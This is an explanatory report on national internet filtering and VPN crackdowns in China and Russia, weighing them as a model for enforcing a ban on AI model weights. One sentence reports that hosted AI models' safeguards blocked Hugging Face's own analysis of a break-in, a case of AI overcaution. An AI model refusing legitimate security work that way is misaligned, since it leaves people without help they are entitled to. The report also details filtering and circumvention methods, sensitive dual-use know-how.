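# National Internet Filtering and VPN Bans as a Model for Enforcing a Ban on AI Model Weights

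## What is national network filtering, and why does it come up in debates about AI model weights?

National network filtering is the practice of blocking or slowing internet traffic, on a government's orders, inside the networks that carry it. Many countries do this on a small scale. Internet providers across Europe, for instance, block child abuse material and some online gambling. China, Russia and Iran filter much more, and they also target the software people use to get around the blocks. Filtering comes up in debates about AI policy because developers publish the weights of some trained models as files that anyone can download. A government that wanted to keep such a file out of its country would have to control what people there can download from abroad, and these three states run the strictest working systems of that kind.

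*A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) divides the censor's work into three steps: deciding what to block, recognising it in passing traffic, and interfering with it. The first step involves setting policy and keeping lists. Most of the technical difficulty lies in the second.

### One download, step by step

When someone at home downloads a large file from a foreign website, her computer first uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to translate the site's name into the numerical IP address that networks use to deliver traffic. The query normally goes to a lookup server, or resolver, run by her internet provider, and this is the easiest place to interfere. The state can order the provider to return a wrong address, an error or nothing. Some Chinese networks also forge the answer in transit. According to Hall and colleagues, anyone can observe this by sending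 a query for a censored name to an unused address in China. A forged reply arrives even though no machine at that address could have sent one. Users can avoid their provider's DNS blocking by switching to a foreign resolver, and newer software encrypts the query so that the provider cannot easily read it.

Once her computer has the address, it starts sending packets, the small units in which data travels. Each packet carries its destination address unencrypted, because routers need it for delivery, so the provider can discard every packet bound for a listed address. Changing resolvers does not get around this block. The user has to send her traffic through another machine first, which is why Hall and colleagues rate IP blocking as extremely effective.

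Blocking by address is also crude. Many unrelated sites may share one address. A site may also have hundreds or thousands of addresses if it uses a content distribution network, a company that keeps copies of its customers' material on servers close to their users. China once dropped all traffic to GitHub, where programmers share code, for three days because of one repository. When a filter stops lawful traffic because it shares an address with the target or resembles it, this is called collateral blocking.

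Next her browser opens an encrypted connection to the site. Encryption hides the page she asks for and the file she receives. But before encryption starts, the browser normally sends the site's name in readable form, in a field called the Server Name Indication (SNI), so that a server hosting several sites can answer with the right security certificate. A censor who reads this field can block one site without blocking others at the same address.

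Reading the SNI requires deep packet inspection, which examines the contents and patterns of traffic as well as its address. The equipment usually inspects a copy of the traffic so that the original keeps moving. When it finds a forbidden name, it can send both computers a forged packet that tells them to close the connection. Deep packet inspection is expensive, and encryption limits what it can find. On a properly encrypted connection, the SNI identifies the site but not the page or file. A state that objects to one file on a site holding a million others can block the whole site or persuade its owner to remove the file.

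Even the site name may become harder to read. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) sets out a new internet standard that encrypts it. A state can respond by blocking every connection that uses the encryption, whatever its destination. China did this in 2020 to a forerunner of the standard, which it could do with little disruption because few ordinary connections used it at the time. Blocking a feature that most browsers had adopted would disrupt more ordinary traffic.

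The packets then cross the provider's network and, finally, the international link. Providers make convenient enforcers because the state can easily list them, they fall under its law, and each carries both the domestic and the foreign traffic of its customers. A censor can also block a great deal at the gateways on international links, but a filter there does not affect traffic between two people inside the country. This hardly matters for a foreign website, since each visit has to cross the border again, but it matters a lot for a file, because people can share it within the country once one copy has come in.

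A state can also slow traffic at any of these points instead of blocking it. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) lists slowing a connection as a form of censorship, alongside removing content, preventing access to it and monitoring the people who request it. The survey cites measurements of Russia's slowing of Twitter to about 130 to 150 kilobits per second. At 150 kilobits per second, text still gets through slowly, but a 100-gigabyte file, an unremarkable size for the weights of a capable AI model, would take about two months to download.

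### What a VPN changes

A virtual private network, or VPN, is an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, which forwards the user's traffic. If the user runs the same download through a VPN server abroad, the provider can no longer see almost any of the details described above. The DNS query, the file site's address and the SNI all travel inside the encrypted connection, and the VPN server requests the file from outside the country. The provider can see little more than a customer exchanging a lot of data with one foreign address, so blocks that depend on the forbidden site's name or address have nothing to match.

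Turkey's attempt to block Twitter and YouTube in March 2014 shows how site filtering can lead a state to consider restricting VPNs. The authorities began with DNS blocking. Hall and colleagues recount that this was so easy to get round that Twitter became more popular in Turkey, until internet providers blocked IP addresses as well. The providers then hijacked requests to the foreign resolvers run by Google and Level 3, a large American network operator. Each step closed an easy way round the block and left harder ones, and users who could no longer get through by changing resolver had a reason to install a VPN. A state in this position must either accept leakage (the share of users, traffic or files that gets through despite the filter) or act against circumvention tools, meaning VPNs, proxies and other software that people use to get past filtering.

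The obvious way to block VPNs is to list their servers' addresses and block those. VPN companies respond by moving to new addresses, which Wendzel and colleagues describe as a constant game of cat and mouse. A censor can also look for the VPN's traffic instead of its address. OpenVPN, a common VPN protocol, marks its messages with codes and produces packets of characteristic sizes, which inspection equipment can detect even though it cannot read the contents. In one experiment described by Wendzel and colleagues, researchers used such patterns to flag suspicious connections, then contacted the servers, whose distinctive timeouts identified them. The method detected even services that disguise their traffic, with few false alarms. The experiment showed what a censor could do, but it did not measure how often national systems succeed.

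Active probing means contacting a suspected server to find out what it runs. China used it very effectively against Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides who is visiting which sites. Developers respond with tools that probes can't recognise, or with tools that hide among popular services so that censors can't block the tool without blocking the service too. The censor then has to decide how much collateral blocking to accept.

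### Blocklists, allowlists and legal pressure

All the measures described so far are blocklists, which let everything through except what the state has listed or learned to recognise. An allowlist, which Russian reporting calls a whitelist, blocks everything the state has not approved. A new VPN server works under a blocklist until someone finds it, but an allowlist blocks it from the start, without anyone having to identify it as a VPN. An allowlist also blocks new lawful services until someone approves them.

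States can apply an allowlist to kinds of traffic as well as to sites. In 2020 Iran deployed a filter that allowed only three protocols on certain channels (DNS, ordinary web traffic and the encryption that secures web traffic) and cut any connection it could not identify. This kind of filtering takes relatively few resources because the approved protocols are easy to recognise. It also forces people back to protocols that the rest of the filtering system can handle.

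Governments also have tools that do not involve inspecting traffic. Police can seize servers in the country, and courts can order cloud companies to cut off customers. American copyright law lets rights holders demand that hosts take down material, and authorities in several countries seize domain names through the registries that administer them. Google and Microsoft agreed to block more than 100,000 search queries in Britain after the government threatened litigation. App stores can remove apps, payment companies can refuse merchants, and governments can punish users for downloading or keeping prohibited material.

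Legal pressure of this kind targets companies and people, while filtering targets traffic. It costs the state far less than filtering and, when the order is narrow, blocks less unrelated material. But it is limited by jurisdiction, because a foreign host with no staff, assets or customers to lose in the country can ignore the order. The state must then consider again what it can do on its own networks.

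### Why a file is harder to control than a service

An AI model's weights are the numbers produced by training, stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, says anyone can download, inspect, modify and run such models on their own infrastructure. Developers who publish weights do not necessarily release the training data. Nor do they necessarily grant an unrestricted right to modify and redistribute the model, as Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

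The companies behind most of the best-known AI products instead keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through an app or website, so they can cut users off. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to block non-Americans from its two most powerful models. Screening every user looked too complicated, so the company took the models offline worldwide. The Commerce Department later reversed its decision on one of the models, according to the law and security publication Lawfare.

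Once a developer has released weights, Dawn notes, neither the company nor a government can take them back. Governments can still punish people who keep or share them, but they have to find those people first, and there is no central place to look. People who have the weights are also free to use them without the developer's approval. After a break-in in July 2026 at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, the safeguards on hosted models blocked the company's own analysis of the attack, so it finished the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model on its own hardware, as Lawfare describes. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that the same freedom extends to cyber attacks.

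The difference also affects how many chances a network filter has to block use. People who use a hosted model connect to it every time, so a filter that misses one connection may block a later one. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says that an individual could easily use a VPN to get around an American block on a Chinese chatbot, though restrictions on apps and payments would still be effective. It also says enforcement would probably be harder against businesses that run the weights themselves, because their data can stay in-house and there is no foreign connection to block after the download.

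People also modify weights and share the new versions. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how an American ban would apply to a Chinese model that a US startup has improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. A list of banned sites does not settle such cases, and a list of banned files settles them only for exact copies. According to Shivam, China's draft export controls could restrict the transfer of some advanced models abroad but would not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

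### The argument

In July 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported new momentum in Washington for a ban on Chinese models, which made enforcement a pressing question. A common worry is that strictly enforcing a weight ban, a law against publishing, hosting, downloading or holding the weights of specified models, would lead a country to build a national firewall. Hosts inside the country would mostly comply because courts can punish them, but copies would stay up on foreign servers, so the state would have to block the downloads on its own networks. People who wanted the files would then use VPNs, so the state would have to block those too. As VPN companies changed addresses and disguised their traffic, the state would widen the block until it inspected nearly all traffic or allowed only what it had approved.

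People dispute several steps of this argument, including whether a weight ban would need to be so strict. Much of the evidence comes from states that have built such systems for other reasons. China's is the largest.

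## How does China's Great Firewall block traffic?

The Great Firewall is the set of systems China uses to filter traffic between its own networks and the rest of the world. *A Wall Behind A Wall* (Wu, Zohaib et al., 2025) describes equipment at the national border that inspects traffic crossing it but not domestic traffic. Several teams build and run the different systems. Outsiders have learned most of what they know about the firewall from experiments. Researchers rent one server in China and another abroad, send test connections containing forbidden site names between them, and record which packets disappear and which forged ones arrive. In September 2025, a leak from one of the firewall's contractors gave researchers documents and code to compare with their results.

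### Lookups, addresses and site names

The firewall usually first affects a user at the DNS lookup, when equipment at the border forges answers to queries for blocked domain names. The forged answer normally arrives before the real one. In 2002 every forged answer gave the same wrong address, but Wu and colleagues note that the system has since begun using many.

This method takes little processing, since the equipment needs only the site's name, and China applies it widely. Zohaib, Zao and colleagues tested about seven million popular site names from Beijing in January 2025 and received forged answers for 106,973 of them (*Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, 2025). The firewall also misses some queries. Earlier studies found that it forges fewer answers at busy hours, which suggests that the equipment can't keep up.

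Even if the computer gets the right address, the firewall may block that address, using a list that seems to change little. The obvious error is to block unrelated sites too. *China Extended its SNI Censorship to QUIC*, a 2025 upb-syssec blog post by Nico Heitmann and colleagues, recounts a single user's 2023 report that one forbidden connection had cut off the address the user had tried and many others belonging to Cloudflare. Cloudflare carries traffic for a huge number of unrelated sites. Nobody established what had triggered the wider block.

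For addresses not on the list, the firewall checks the SNI and breaks connections to forbidden names by sending forged closing messages. For the next three minutes it also breaks any new connection from that user to the same port on the same server, which can make permitted sites hosted there unreachable. Wu and colleagues distinguished three kinds of forged packet, which they attribute to three separate parts of the firewall. The firewall treats unencrypted web requests the same way. In January 2025 tests, Zohaib and colleagues found 102,216 names blocked on encrypted connections and 105,488 on unencrypted ones.

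Whether the firewall blocks a site also depends on which side of the border the connection starts from. In July 2024 Wu and colleagues sent the same 10,000 popular site names across the border in both directions. The firewall blocked about 479 of them when the connection began in China and 411 when it began outside. Google, the *New York Times* and Docker, which programmers use to distribute packaged software, were among the sites blocked only when the connection began in China. Studies that measure from abroad, which is easier and safer, therefore undercount blocked sites.

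### Decrypting the first packet of QUIC

QUIC is a newer protocol that browsers use instead of the older kind of encrypted connection when a site supports it. Cloudflare estimated in 2024 that it accounted for over 30% of web requests. QUIC encrypts even the first packet, which contains the site name. But the two computers have not yet agreed on a secret at that stage, so the sender uses a key that anyone can work out from the packet's readable header. A network that carries the packet can therefore decrypt it with some computation.

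To filter QUIC by site name, a censor has to do that computation for the first packet of every new connection. China began doing this on 7 April 2024. Zohaib and colleagues call it the first nationwide targeted filtering of QUIC, though Heitmann's group says Russia had an earlier and much cruder version.

Zohaib and colleagues studied the system from seven servers in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou and six abroad, using software that let them send custom opening packets. They found that the equipment saves work by skipping packets whose port numbers make them look like replies from a server. When they applied the same rule to an hour of traffic at an American university, it left about 30% of the packets to check and still covered 92% of QUIC's opening packets.

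A forbidden first QUIC packet still gets through. The firewall then drops everything the user sends to that port on that server for 180 seconds, but packets from the server still arrive. It drops packets instead of forging a closing message because QUIC ignores such forgeries. In over 90% of cases the block began within a second, although the slowest took 7.5 seconds. A very short exchange might finish before the block begins, but a large download would not.

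Heitmann's group ran its own test between a server in China and one in Germany in March and April 2025. In 58% of attempts with a forbidden name, the firewall blocked all further packets to the same port on the server. In 37% it blocked the original connection but not every new one, and in 5% it did nothing. The blocks again lasted three minutes. The group suspects that one set of equipment reads the packets and another drops them, which would let China add a new protocol to the first without rebuilding the second.

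To measure the QUIC blocklist, Zohaib and colleagues ran the seven million names through ten Beijing servers between October 2024 and January 2025. They repeated each test ten times, between three and six in the morning, when the filter worked best. The firewall blocked 58,207 names over QUIC at some point, a little over half as many as were on its DNS list. The real gap is probably wider, because the QUIC count covers three months and the DNS count covers one week.

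The four lists (DNS, unencrypted web, encrypted web and QUIC) share only 40,447 names, about a quarter of all the names on any of them. More than 35,000 entries on the QUIC list are subdomains of googlevideo.com, probably because of one broad rule. About a third of the sites on the QUIC list don't support QUIC, and the researchers could not tell whether China had listed those in advance or under a rule unrelated to QUIC.

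Decryption makes this filter unusually sensitive to load. For a week in November 2024, the researchers sent forbidden first packets around the clock. The firewall blocked the largest share in the early morning and the smallest during the day. To test whether load explained this pattern, they sent rising volumes of QUIC first packets across the border, set to expire before they reached anyone's computer. As the volume rose, more connections from a separate forbidden set got through. An equal volume of packets filled with random bytes had no such effect, so the decryption, rather than the amount of traffic, seems to overload the equipment.

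The three-minute block also exposes China to attack. The firewall does not check that a first packet comes from its apparent sender, so an outsider can forge one and make the firewall cut off somebody else. The researchers tried this on their own servers, attempting to cut off those in 32 Amazon data-centre regions from a machine in Guangzhou. The attack badly disrupted connections with 17 regions and had no effect on eight. They reported the flaw to China's computer emergency response team, since an attacker could use it to cut the country off from foreign DNS servers.

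Ordinary software updates have also weakened the filter. In September 2024, Chrome's first packets became too large to send in one piece, partly because of new encryption keys designed to resist quantum computers, and the firewall did not reassemble them. A Firefox release in April 2025 unintentionally had a similar effect. As of January 2025, the firewall also did not block QUIC connections that used Encrypted Client Hello, the new standard for hiding site names, unless the outer name, which stays readable, was on its blocklist. Browsers now send a dummy version of the encrypted field even to sites that don't support it, so blocking every connection that contains the field would disrupt a lot of lawful traffic.

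For ordinary browsing, the QUIC filter is a backup, because browsers generally connect over the older protocol first and the older filters block them there. It matters more for VPNs and proxies that run over QUIC. Cloudflare's WARP, a VPN that had recently moved to QUIC, could not finish starting up because the domain name it connects to was on the firewall's blocklist.

### Recognising proxies

To stop a VPN or proxy, the firewall has to detect the tool itself. China has used active probing against both Tor and Shadowsocks, a proxy protocol popular with Chinese users. Wu and colleagues report that developers have built successful defences against the probes.

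In early November 2021, the firewall began to block some of these tools without contacting their servers. It targeted protocols that encrypt every byte they send, including the opening message, so that an observer has no pattern to match. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu, Sippe et al., 2023) shows that the firewall exempted traffic that looked like something else and blocked the rest, rather than trying to define what fully encrypted traffic looks like.

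The exemptions were crude and quick to compute. A connection passed if its first bytes matched a common protocol or contained enough readable text in the right places. It also passed if its proportions of ones and zeros were far from equal, since encrypted data has roughly equal numbers of each. Connections that met none of these conditions became candidates for blocking.

A rule that blocks whatever it does not exempt catches tools that the censor has never seen, but it also catches lawful software whose traffic happens to look random. The researchers ran the inferred rule on live traffic at a university and found that it would block about 0.6% of normal connections. China applied the rule more narrowly. According to a summary of the paper by Lantern, which develops a circumvention tool, the firewall blocked only about 26% of qualifying connections, and only in the address ranges of popular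 data centres, where people rent servers to run proxies. The rule did not affect 98% of the addresses in the researchers' scan. These limits presumably reduced both the computing load and the collateral blocking, but they also left a good deal of proxy traffic unblocked.

This blocking ended on 15 March 2023, according to slides on the study by GFW Report, a group that monitors the firewall. That was two days after the close of the annual parliamentary session that gave Xi Jinping another term as president. The slides also show that a separate campaign against proxies using the web's standard encryption began on 5 October 2022, shortly before a Communist Party congress. These dates suggest, but don't prove, that the firewall tightens around political events.

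### Henan's own firewall

In August 2023, people in Henan, China's third most populous province, began reporting that they could not open sites that worked elsewhere in the country. Wu and colleagues rented servers in the provincial capital and found a second firewall there. Like the national system, it reads site names and forges messages that close the connection, but its forgeries contain ten bytes of filler that the national ones lack. It acts on traffic leaving the province, even when the destination is elsewhere in China.

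It could therefore block a server in another Chinese city by name, which the border equipment cannot do. The researchers saw no blocking between two machines inside Henan, but both were in the same data centre, so the test is weak evidence about traffic within the province generally.

Researchers tested a million popular domain names every day and 227 million registered ones every week between November 2023 and March 2025, with a seven-month gap in 2024. The Henan system blocked 4.2 million of them, while the national system blocked 741,542, according to Radio Free Asia's *Regional Chinese censorship more aggressive than national Great Firewall* (2025). Much of the difference came from Henan's broad rules, including one that blocked every domain ending in .com.au, the usual ending for Australian businesses.

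The equipment in Henan broke all 1,000 consecutive connections that the researchers made to a forbidden name. But it recognised forbidden names only in packets with the shortest possible header, and in an hour of traffic at an American university, only about a fifth of packets had one. If traffic in Henan is similar, the system catches around 20% of the connections it is meant to block. It also blocks millions of harmless sites.

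All of these measurements come from one provider, China Unicom, and users report that other providers in the province filter differently. Similar tests in six other cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Nanjing, found no regional firewall. But a network engineer in neighbouring Hebei told Radio Free Asia that his province, Tibet and Xinjiang had run comparable systems for at least four years. The tests can't rule this out, because they used servers in commercial data centres and looked only at encrypted web connections. Home and mobile connections could be filtered quite differently.

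### What the Geedge leak added

On 11 September 2025 activists published about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks, a company founded in 2018, and MESA, a related laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geedge's chief scientist is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall. Mingshi Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* calls this the largest leak of internal documents in the firewall's history and says the files include source code, work logs and internal messages. The files show that Geedge worked for the governments of Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian. *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System*, by Human Rights in China, describes provincial systems that Geedge built separately from the national firewall. The failure to find a regional firewall in Nanjing, the capital of Jiangsu, in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

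Researchers have used the leaked code to check Geedge's link to the national system. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built and ran a working copy of Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway. They found that parts of the Great Firewall share quirks in its behaviour, such as the way it generates random numbers. They concluded that the gateway is one of the firewall's three known filtering systems, according to the security newsletter Risky Business. This is stronger evidence than the company's personnel or contracts could provide, because it ties particular software to traffic that outsiders can observe.

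In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) used the leak to measure blocking by extracting 6.9 million working domain names from the files and testing each one 25 times. Queries from Guangzhou and Nanjing returned forged DNS answers for 218,339 of the names, and 97% of those were on neither of the lists that censorship researchers normally test. Studies based on popular or politically sensitive sites have evidently missed many blocked domains. Most of the names in the files are not official targets, since Geedge treated its customers' blocklists as confidential. Many seem to come from recordings of real traffic.

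The files also include software for discovering VPN servers and a list of servers belonging to NordVPN, a large commercial provider. Geedge had a program that took VPN apps apart to find the domains, addresses and traffic patterns a filter could use to block them. A document on a mobile network in Quanzhou, a city in Fujian, describes rules against gambling sites and fraudulent apps, and a list of approved sites. It also describes the interception of Android app downloads, so the gateway's operators were already trying to stop people obtaining particular kinds of software.

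Geedge also sold its system abroad. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that journalists and rights groups, including Amnesty International and the Tor Project, studied the documents for almost a year. The known customers are Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and one unidentified country. When Sheffey and colleagues tested the 6.9 million names abroad, they found 113,796 blocked in Pakistan and 3,131 in Myanmar, but those counts don't show whose equipment did the blocking. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes the product as turnkey infrastructure. A government can now get national filtering without repeating China's decades of engineering, but it still needs people to run the system and control over its telecom operators.

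Staff are still needed partly because the equipment's assessments are unreliable. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), by the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law, draws on an analysis of the leak by the research group InterSecLab. In the exported systems, AI software scores how suspicious traffic and users are, and human analysts review the alerts, adjust the sensitivity and decide what to do.

### Licences, sellers and domestic substitutes

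Chinese law restricted private routes across the border before commercial VPNs were common. State Council rules from 1996, amended in 1997, require international traffic to use channels provided by the state telecom network and allow the police to fine violators up to 15,000 yuan (about $2,100). In January 2017 the industry ministry barred companies from selling cross-border connections, including VPNs, without its approval. A business can still lease an international line from a licensed operator for its own internal use. VPNs are therefore legal for approved purposes, and the state knows who has an approved one.

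VPN sellers face much heavier penalties than users. In December 2017 a court in the southern region of Guangxi sentenced a man who had sold VPN access without a licence to five and a half years in prison and a fine of 500,000 yuan. Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese app store the same year. Legal experts quoted by New Kerala (2026), an Indian news site, say ordinary users are in a legal grey area and have faced little more than occasional fines. A draft cybercrime law might change that, but its effect on users is unclear.

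The market has survived anyway. Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, found 3,431 active sellers of the proxy subscriptions that Chinese users call airports, most costing a few dollars a month. Customers connect to a server inside China, which forwards their traffic to one abroad, reportedly over a leased private line. This route avoids the congested public links at the border, and in the researchers' tests it was often faster than an ordinary connection to a foreign site that China doesn't block.

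The police can also reach the operators, who live in China and usually take payment through Alipay or WeChat Pay, which the government monitors. The authorities frequently close airports. Sellers disguise their income, and one made its payment page look like that of a liquor and tobacco shop. Many sellers also censor their own customers, perhaps to attract less attention. Of the 15 airports the researchers tested, 12 blocked sites about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and nine blocked foreign news outlets.

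*Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) reports that VPNs used to be relatively easy to get, but that a crackdown in recent years has put them out of easy reach of average users. In June 2026 New Kerala reported a notice ordering customers to remove VPNs and proxies or face immediate disconnection and the loss of their data, without a refund. The industry ministry had also invited the big state telecom companies to a meeting about unauthorised cross-border connections, especially dedicated lines. If the ministry could identify every misused line, it would disrupt the "airports" (commercial proxy services) that rely on these lines to carry traffic the border filter handles badly.

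Identity checks support the firewall. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to verify customers' identities before providing internet access, phone numbers or messaging services. Someone who buys a proxy subscription with a Chinese phone number and payment app leaves records that investigators can trace, even if the firewall never detects the traffic.

Most people have less reason to go to this trouble because domestic services replace the blocked foreign ones. WeChat handles messaging, Weibo handles public posts and Douyin handles short videos. The companies that run them can remove content on their own systems, so encryption on the network doesn't stop them. Law describes a case from September 2025, after a live microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message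 stayed visible on his computer but vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague.

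## How did Russia go from a children's protection blocklist to attacking VPNs?

Russia let thousands of private internet providers develop before it added controls, one law at a time. Each law came with a stated purpose, so readers can compare what officials said a power was for with how they later used it.

### The 2012 registry

On 11 July 2012 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed amendments to a law on protecting children from harmful information. The amendments required Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, to keep a registry of banned sites and addresses. *New Rules for Internet* (Richter, 2012) reports that government agencies could list three categories of material without going to court: child pornography, making and selling drugs, and methods of suicide. Courts could add anything else they found illegal, so breaches of advertising, copyright or personal data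 law could also put a site on the registry.

Network blocking was the last step. When Roskomnadzor objected to a page, the hosting company had 24 hours to tell the site's owner, who had another 24 hours to remove it. If the owner did nothing, the host had to cut off access. The address went on the registry only if that also failed, and every internet provider then had a day to block it or risk losing its licence.

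Russian internet companies foresaw that the blocklist might lead to wider censorship. The Moscow Times (2012) reported that the Russian Wikipedia shut down for 24 hours in protest, and that the search company Yandex crossed out the word "everything" in its slogan, "you can find everything". In FIDH's *OPEN LETTER to The Upper House of the Parliament*, human rights groups objected that the bill did not define illegal information precisely and that site owners could appeal only after being blocked. They also warned that blocking by address would block unrelated sites too.

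The registry grew. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma bans 'childfree propaganda'* (2024) reported that in November 2024 the Duma added material that promotes "a conscious refusal to have children". TorrentFreak's *Russia VPN Crackdown Revelation* cites the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, which counted over 500,000 websites blocked in 2024 and more than 1.8 million in all.

For years the weak point was the providers, who did the blocking with whatever equipment they had. In 2015 Roskomnadzor started installing sensors called Revizor, which requested banned sites from inside providers' networks and triggered automatic fines when a site opened. The Anti-Corruption Foundation (ACF), the opposition group that Alexei Navalny founded, describes the sensors in *Access Denied* (2026). ACF is a party to this conflict, since it builds apps designed to survive Russian blocking, but it also has unusual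 first-hand experience of the system.

### The 2017 law on VPNs

Anyone with a VPN could bypass the registry. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin signed amendments that the Kremlin said were necessary to stop the spread of illegal content online. The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Prohibiting VPNs* quotes Leonid Levin, head of the Duma's information committee, promising that "there will be no fines or punishment for users".

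The law let a VPN service stay in business if it blocked the sites on the registry for its own customers, and only a service that refused faced blocking. In practice this excluded most of the services people wanted, because they wanted a VPN in order to reach blocked sites. Enforcement was slow at first, but by May 2023 Roskomnadzor had blocked, disrupted or threatened 42 providers, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia leads globally in VPN service expansion despite government crackdown* (2023).

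### The 2019 law and the state's own equipment

The "sovereign internet" law took effect in November 2019, after an embarrassing failure in 2018 to block the messaging app Telegram by IP address. The government argued that foreign powers might disconnect Russia from the global internet, so the country needed backup infrastructure that the state could run by itself. The law required internet providers to install equipment called TSPU, a Russian abbreviation for "technical means of countering threats".

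In the first use of TSPU that the authorities acknowledged, Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter in March 2021 for failing to comply with Russian censorship rules, which had nothing to do with disconnection (Human Rights Watch, *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked*, 2025). The same law also created a national DNS system, which officials presented as a way to keep Russian site names working if the foreign servers at the top of the global DNS stopped answering. But in February 2026 Roskomnadzor removed the names of YouTube, Facebook, WhatsApp and major foreign news outlets from the national system, so anyone who relied on it was told that these sites did not exist. *Behind the curtain* (2026), by the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona, found that this made little difference, since most of the sites were already blocked and users could switch to a foreign resolver.

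China's Great Firewall concentrates its inspection at the border. Russia had too many providers with too many connections for that to work, so the state put its TSPU devices inside the providers' networks, close to the customers. Measurements that ACF cites found more than a million Russian addresses behind TSPU devices in 650 networks, with about 70% of the devices no more than two network steps from the user. Small providers, those carrying up to 10 gigabits per second, can avoid hosting a device only by sending all their traffic through a larger provider that has one.

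The General Radio Frequency Centre, a state enterprise under Roskomnadzor, runs the equipment remotely. The provider supplies space, electricity and a connection. According to ACF, the provider cannot switch the device off, yet is liable for any traffic that bypasses it.

The change took blocking decisions away from providers and out of public view. Under the old system, providers worked from the state's public registry, and how well a block worked depended on their skill and willingness. Through TSPU, Roskomnadzor can apply one rule across the country within moments, even to targets that are not on the registry. Human Rights Watch says these have included Google services, VPNs and media sites. Officials tend to deny such blocks. When YouTube slowed drastically in July 2024, they largely blamed Google's ageing equipment, an explanation Google disputed.

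The devices also sit directly in the path of the traffic, whereas the Chinese system mostly inspects a copy, so when it filters QUIC it acts only after the forbidden first packet has got through. For *On Russia's Early Introduction of QUIC SNI Censorship*, Heitmann, Niere and colleagues sent test packets from servers in Moscow, Saint Petersburg and Novosibirsk to one in Germany in March and April 2026. The Russian equipment dropped the forbidden packet itself, then everything else on that connection for seven minutes. It blocked 2,644 of the 100,000 most popular site names, and appeared to use the same list for QUIC as for older encrypted connections.

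In March 2022, just after invading Ukraine, Russia began dropping all QUIC traffic leaving the country. By July 2023 at the latest, it had replaced this blanket block with filtering by site name, at least nine months before China began doing so. Researchers outside Russia missed the change for about three years, although users had discussed it on Russian-language forums. The filter still has gaps, such as ignoring the updated version of QUIC.

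### The blocks of 2022 and the providers who went around them

Russia began using the equipment heavily during the war. On 1 March 2022 Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter on home connections, accusing it of spreading false information about Ukraine, and on 4 March it blocked Twitter completely. It blocked Facebook the same day, after Facebook's owner, Meta, restricted four Russian state media accounts. It blocked Instagram a week later. By mid-2025 the authorities had blocked more than 236,000 sources for alleged "fakes" about the war, according to Human Rights Watch. These measures had little to do with protecting children or keeping the Russian internet running if it were cut off from abroad.

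Providers had some reason to resist the filtering, since their customers wanted YouTube. In July 2022 parliament introduced fines of up to 5 million roubles (about $62,500) for providers that failed to install TSPU or to send their traffic through it, with up to three years in prison for repeated violations. In August 2024, after some providers tried to speed up YouTube, Roskomnadzor reportedly sent providers a letter demanding that they stop routing traffic around TSPU.

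Russia then brought administrative cases against internet providers whose traffic bypassed the TSPU. Mediazona's *YouTube access fines* (2026) found at least ten rulings by magistrates in Moscow and Saint Petersburg, most of them from early 2026, and a guilty verdict in every case whose outcome was known. An inspector would open a banned site, usually YouTube, through the provider's network and then check the TSPU records. If the site loaded and the TSPU had no record of the request, the traffic must have gone around it. Most of the fines were 250,000 roubles (about $3,100), half the legal minimum, because the courts took the companies' finances into account. On 2 February, one Moscow judge issued five nearly identical rulings.

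Only one provider, Avantel, put up a real defence, in December 2024. Its lawyers said that the traffic had come from a larger operator with its own TSPU, and that the device had missed it because of a Cloudflare feature that "makes it possible to create gaps in the TSPU system". The magistrate rejected this and fined Avantel 500,000 roubles, so a provider can evidently be found guilty even when the state's own equipment may have been at fault. The reasons for the other bypasses remain unclear. Some companies may have bypassed the equipment deliberately to keep customers happy, but an inspector would see the same thing if a subcontractor had made a mistake.

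The cases may also speed up the industry's consolidation, and fewer, larger providers would be easier to supervise. Rodeheffer, in *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet*, cites 28 violations fined between October 2025 and March 2026, along with proposals for fines of 4 million roubles and licences costing up to 50 million. Ministry officials were also discussing a power to withdraw a provider's licence without a court order. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, expects such licensing rules to reduce competition further.

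### The 2024 and 2025 rules on talking and searching

In March 2024 the authorities extended the laws, which had covered sites, VPN services and providers, to ban spreading information about ways around the blocks. A year later Roskomnadzor claimed to have blocked at least 8,700 websites under the ban. In November 2024 it began using TSPU to drop connections to Cloudflare that used Encrypted Client Hello, the standard that hides the site name. Cloudflare had started turning the standard on by default for its customers only weeks earlier, and thousands of sites stopped opening. The connections were easy to block because Cloudflare gave them all the same readable outer name.

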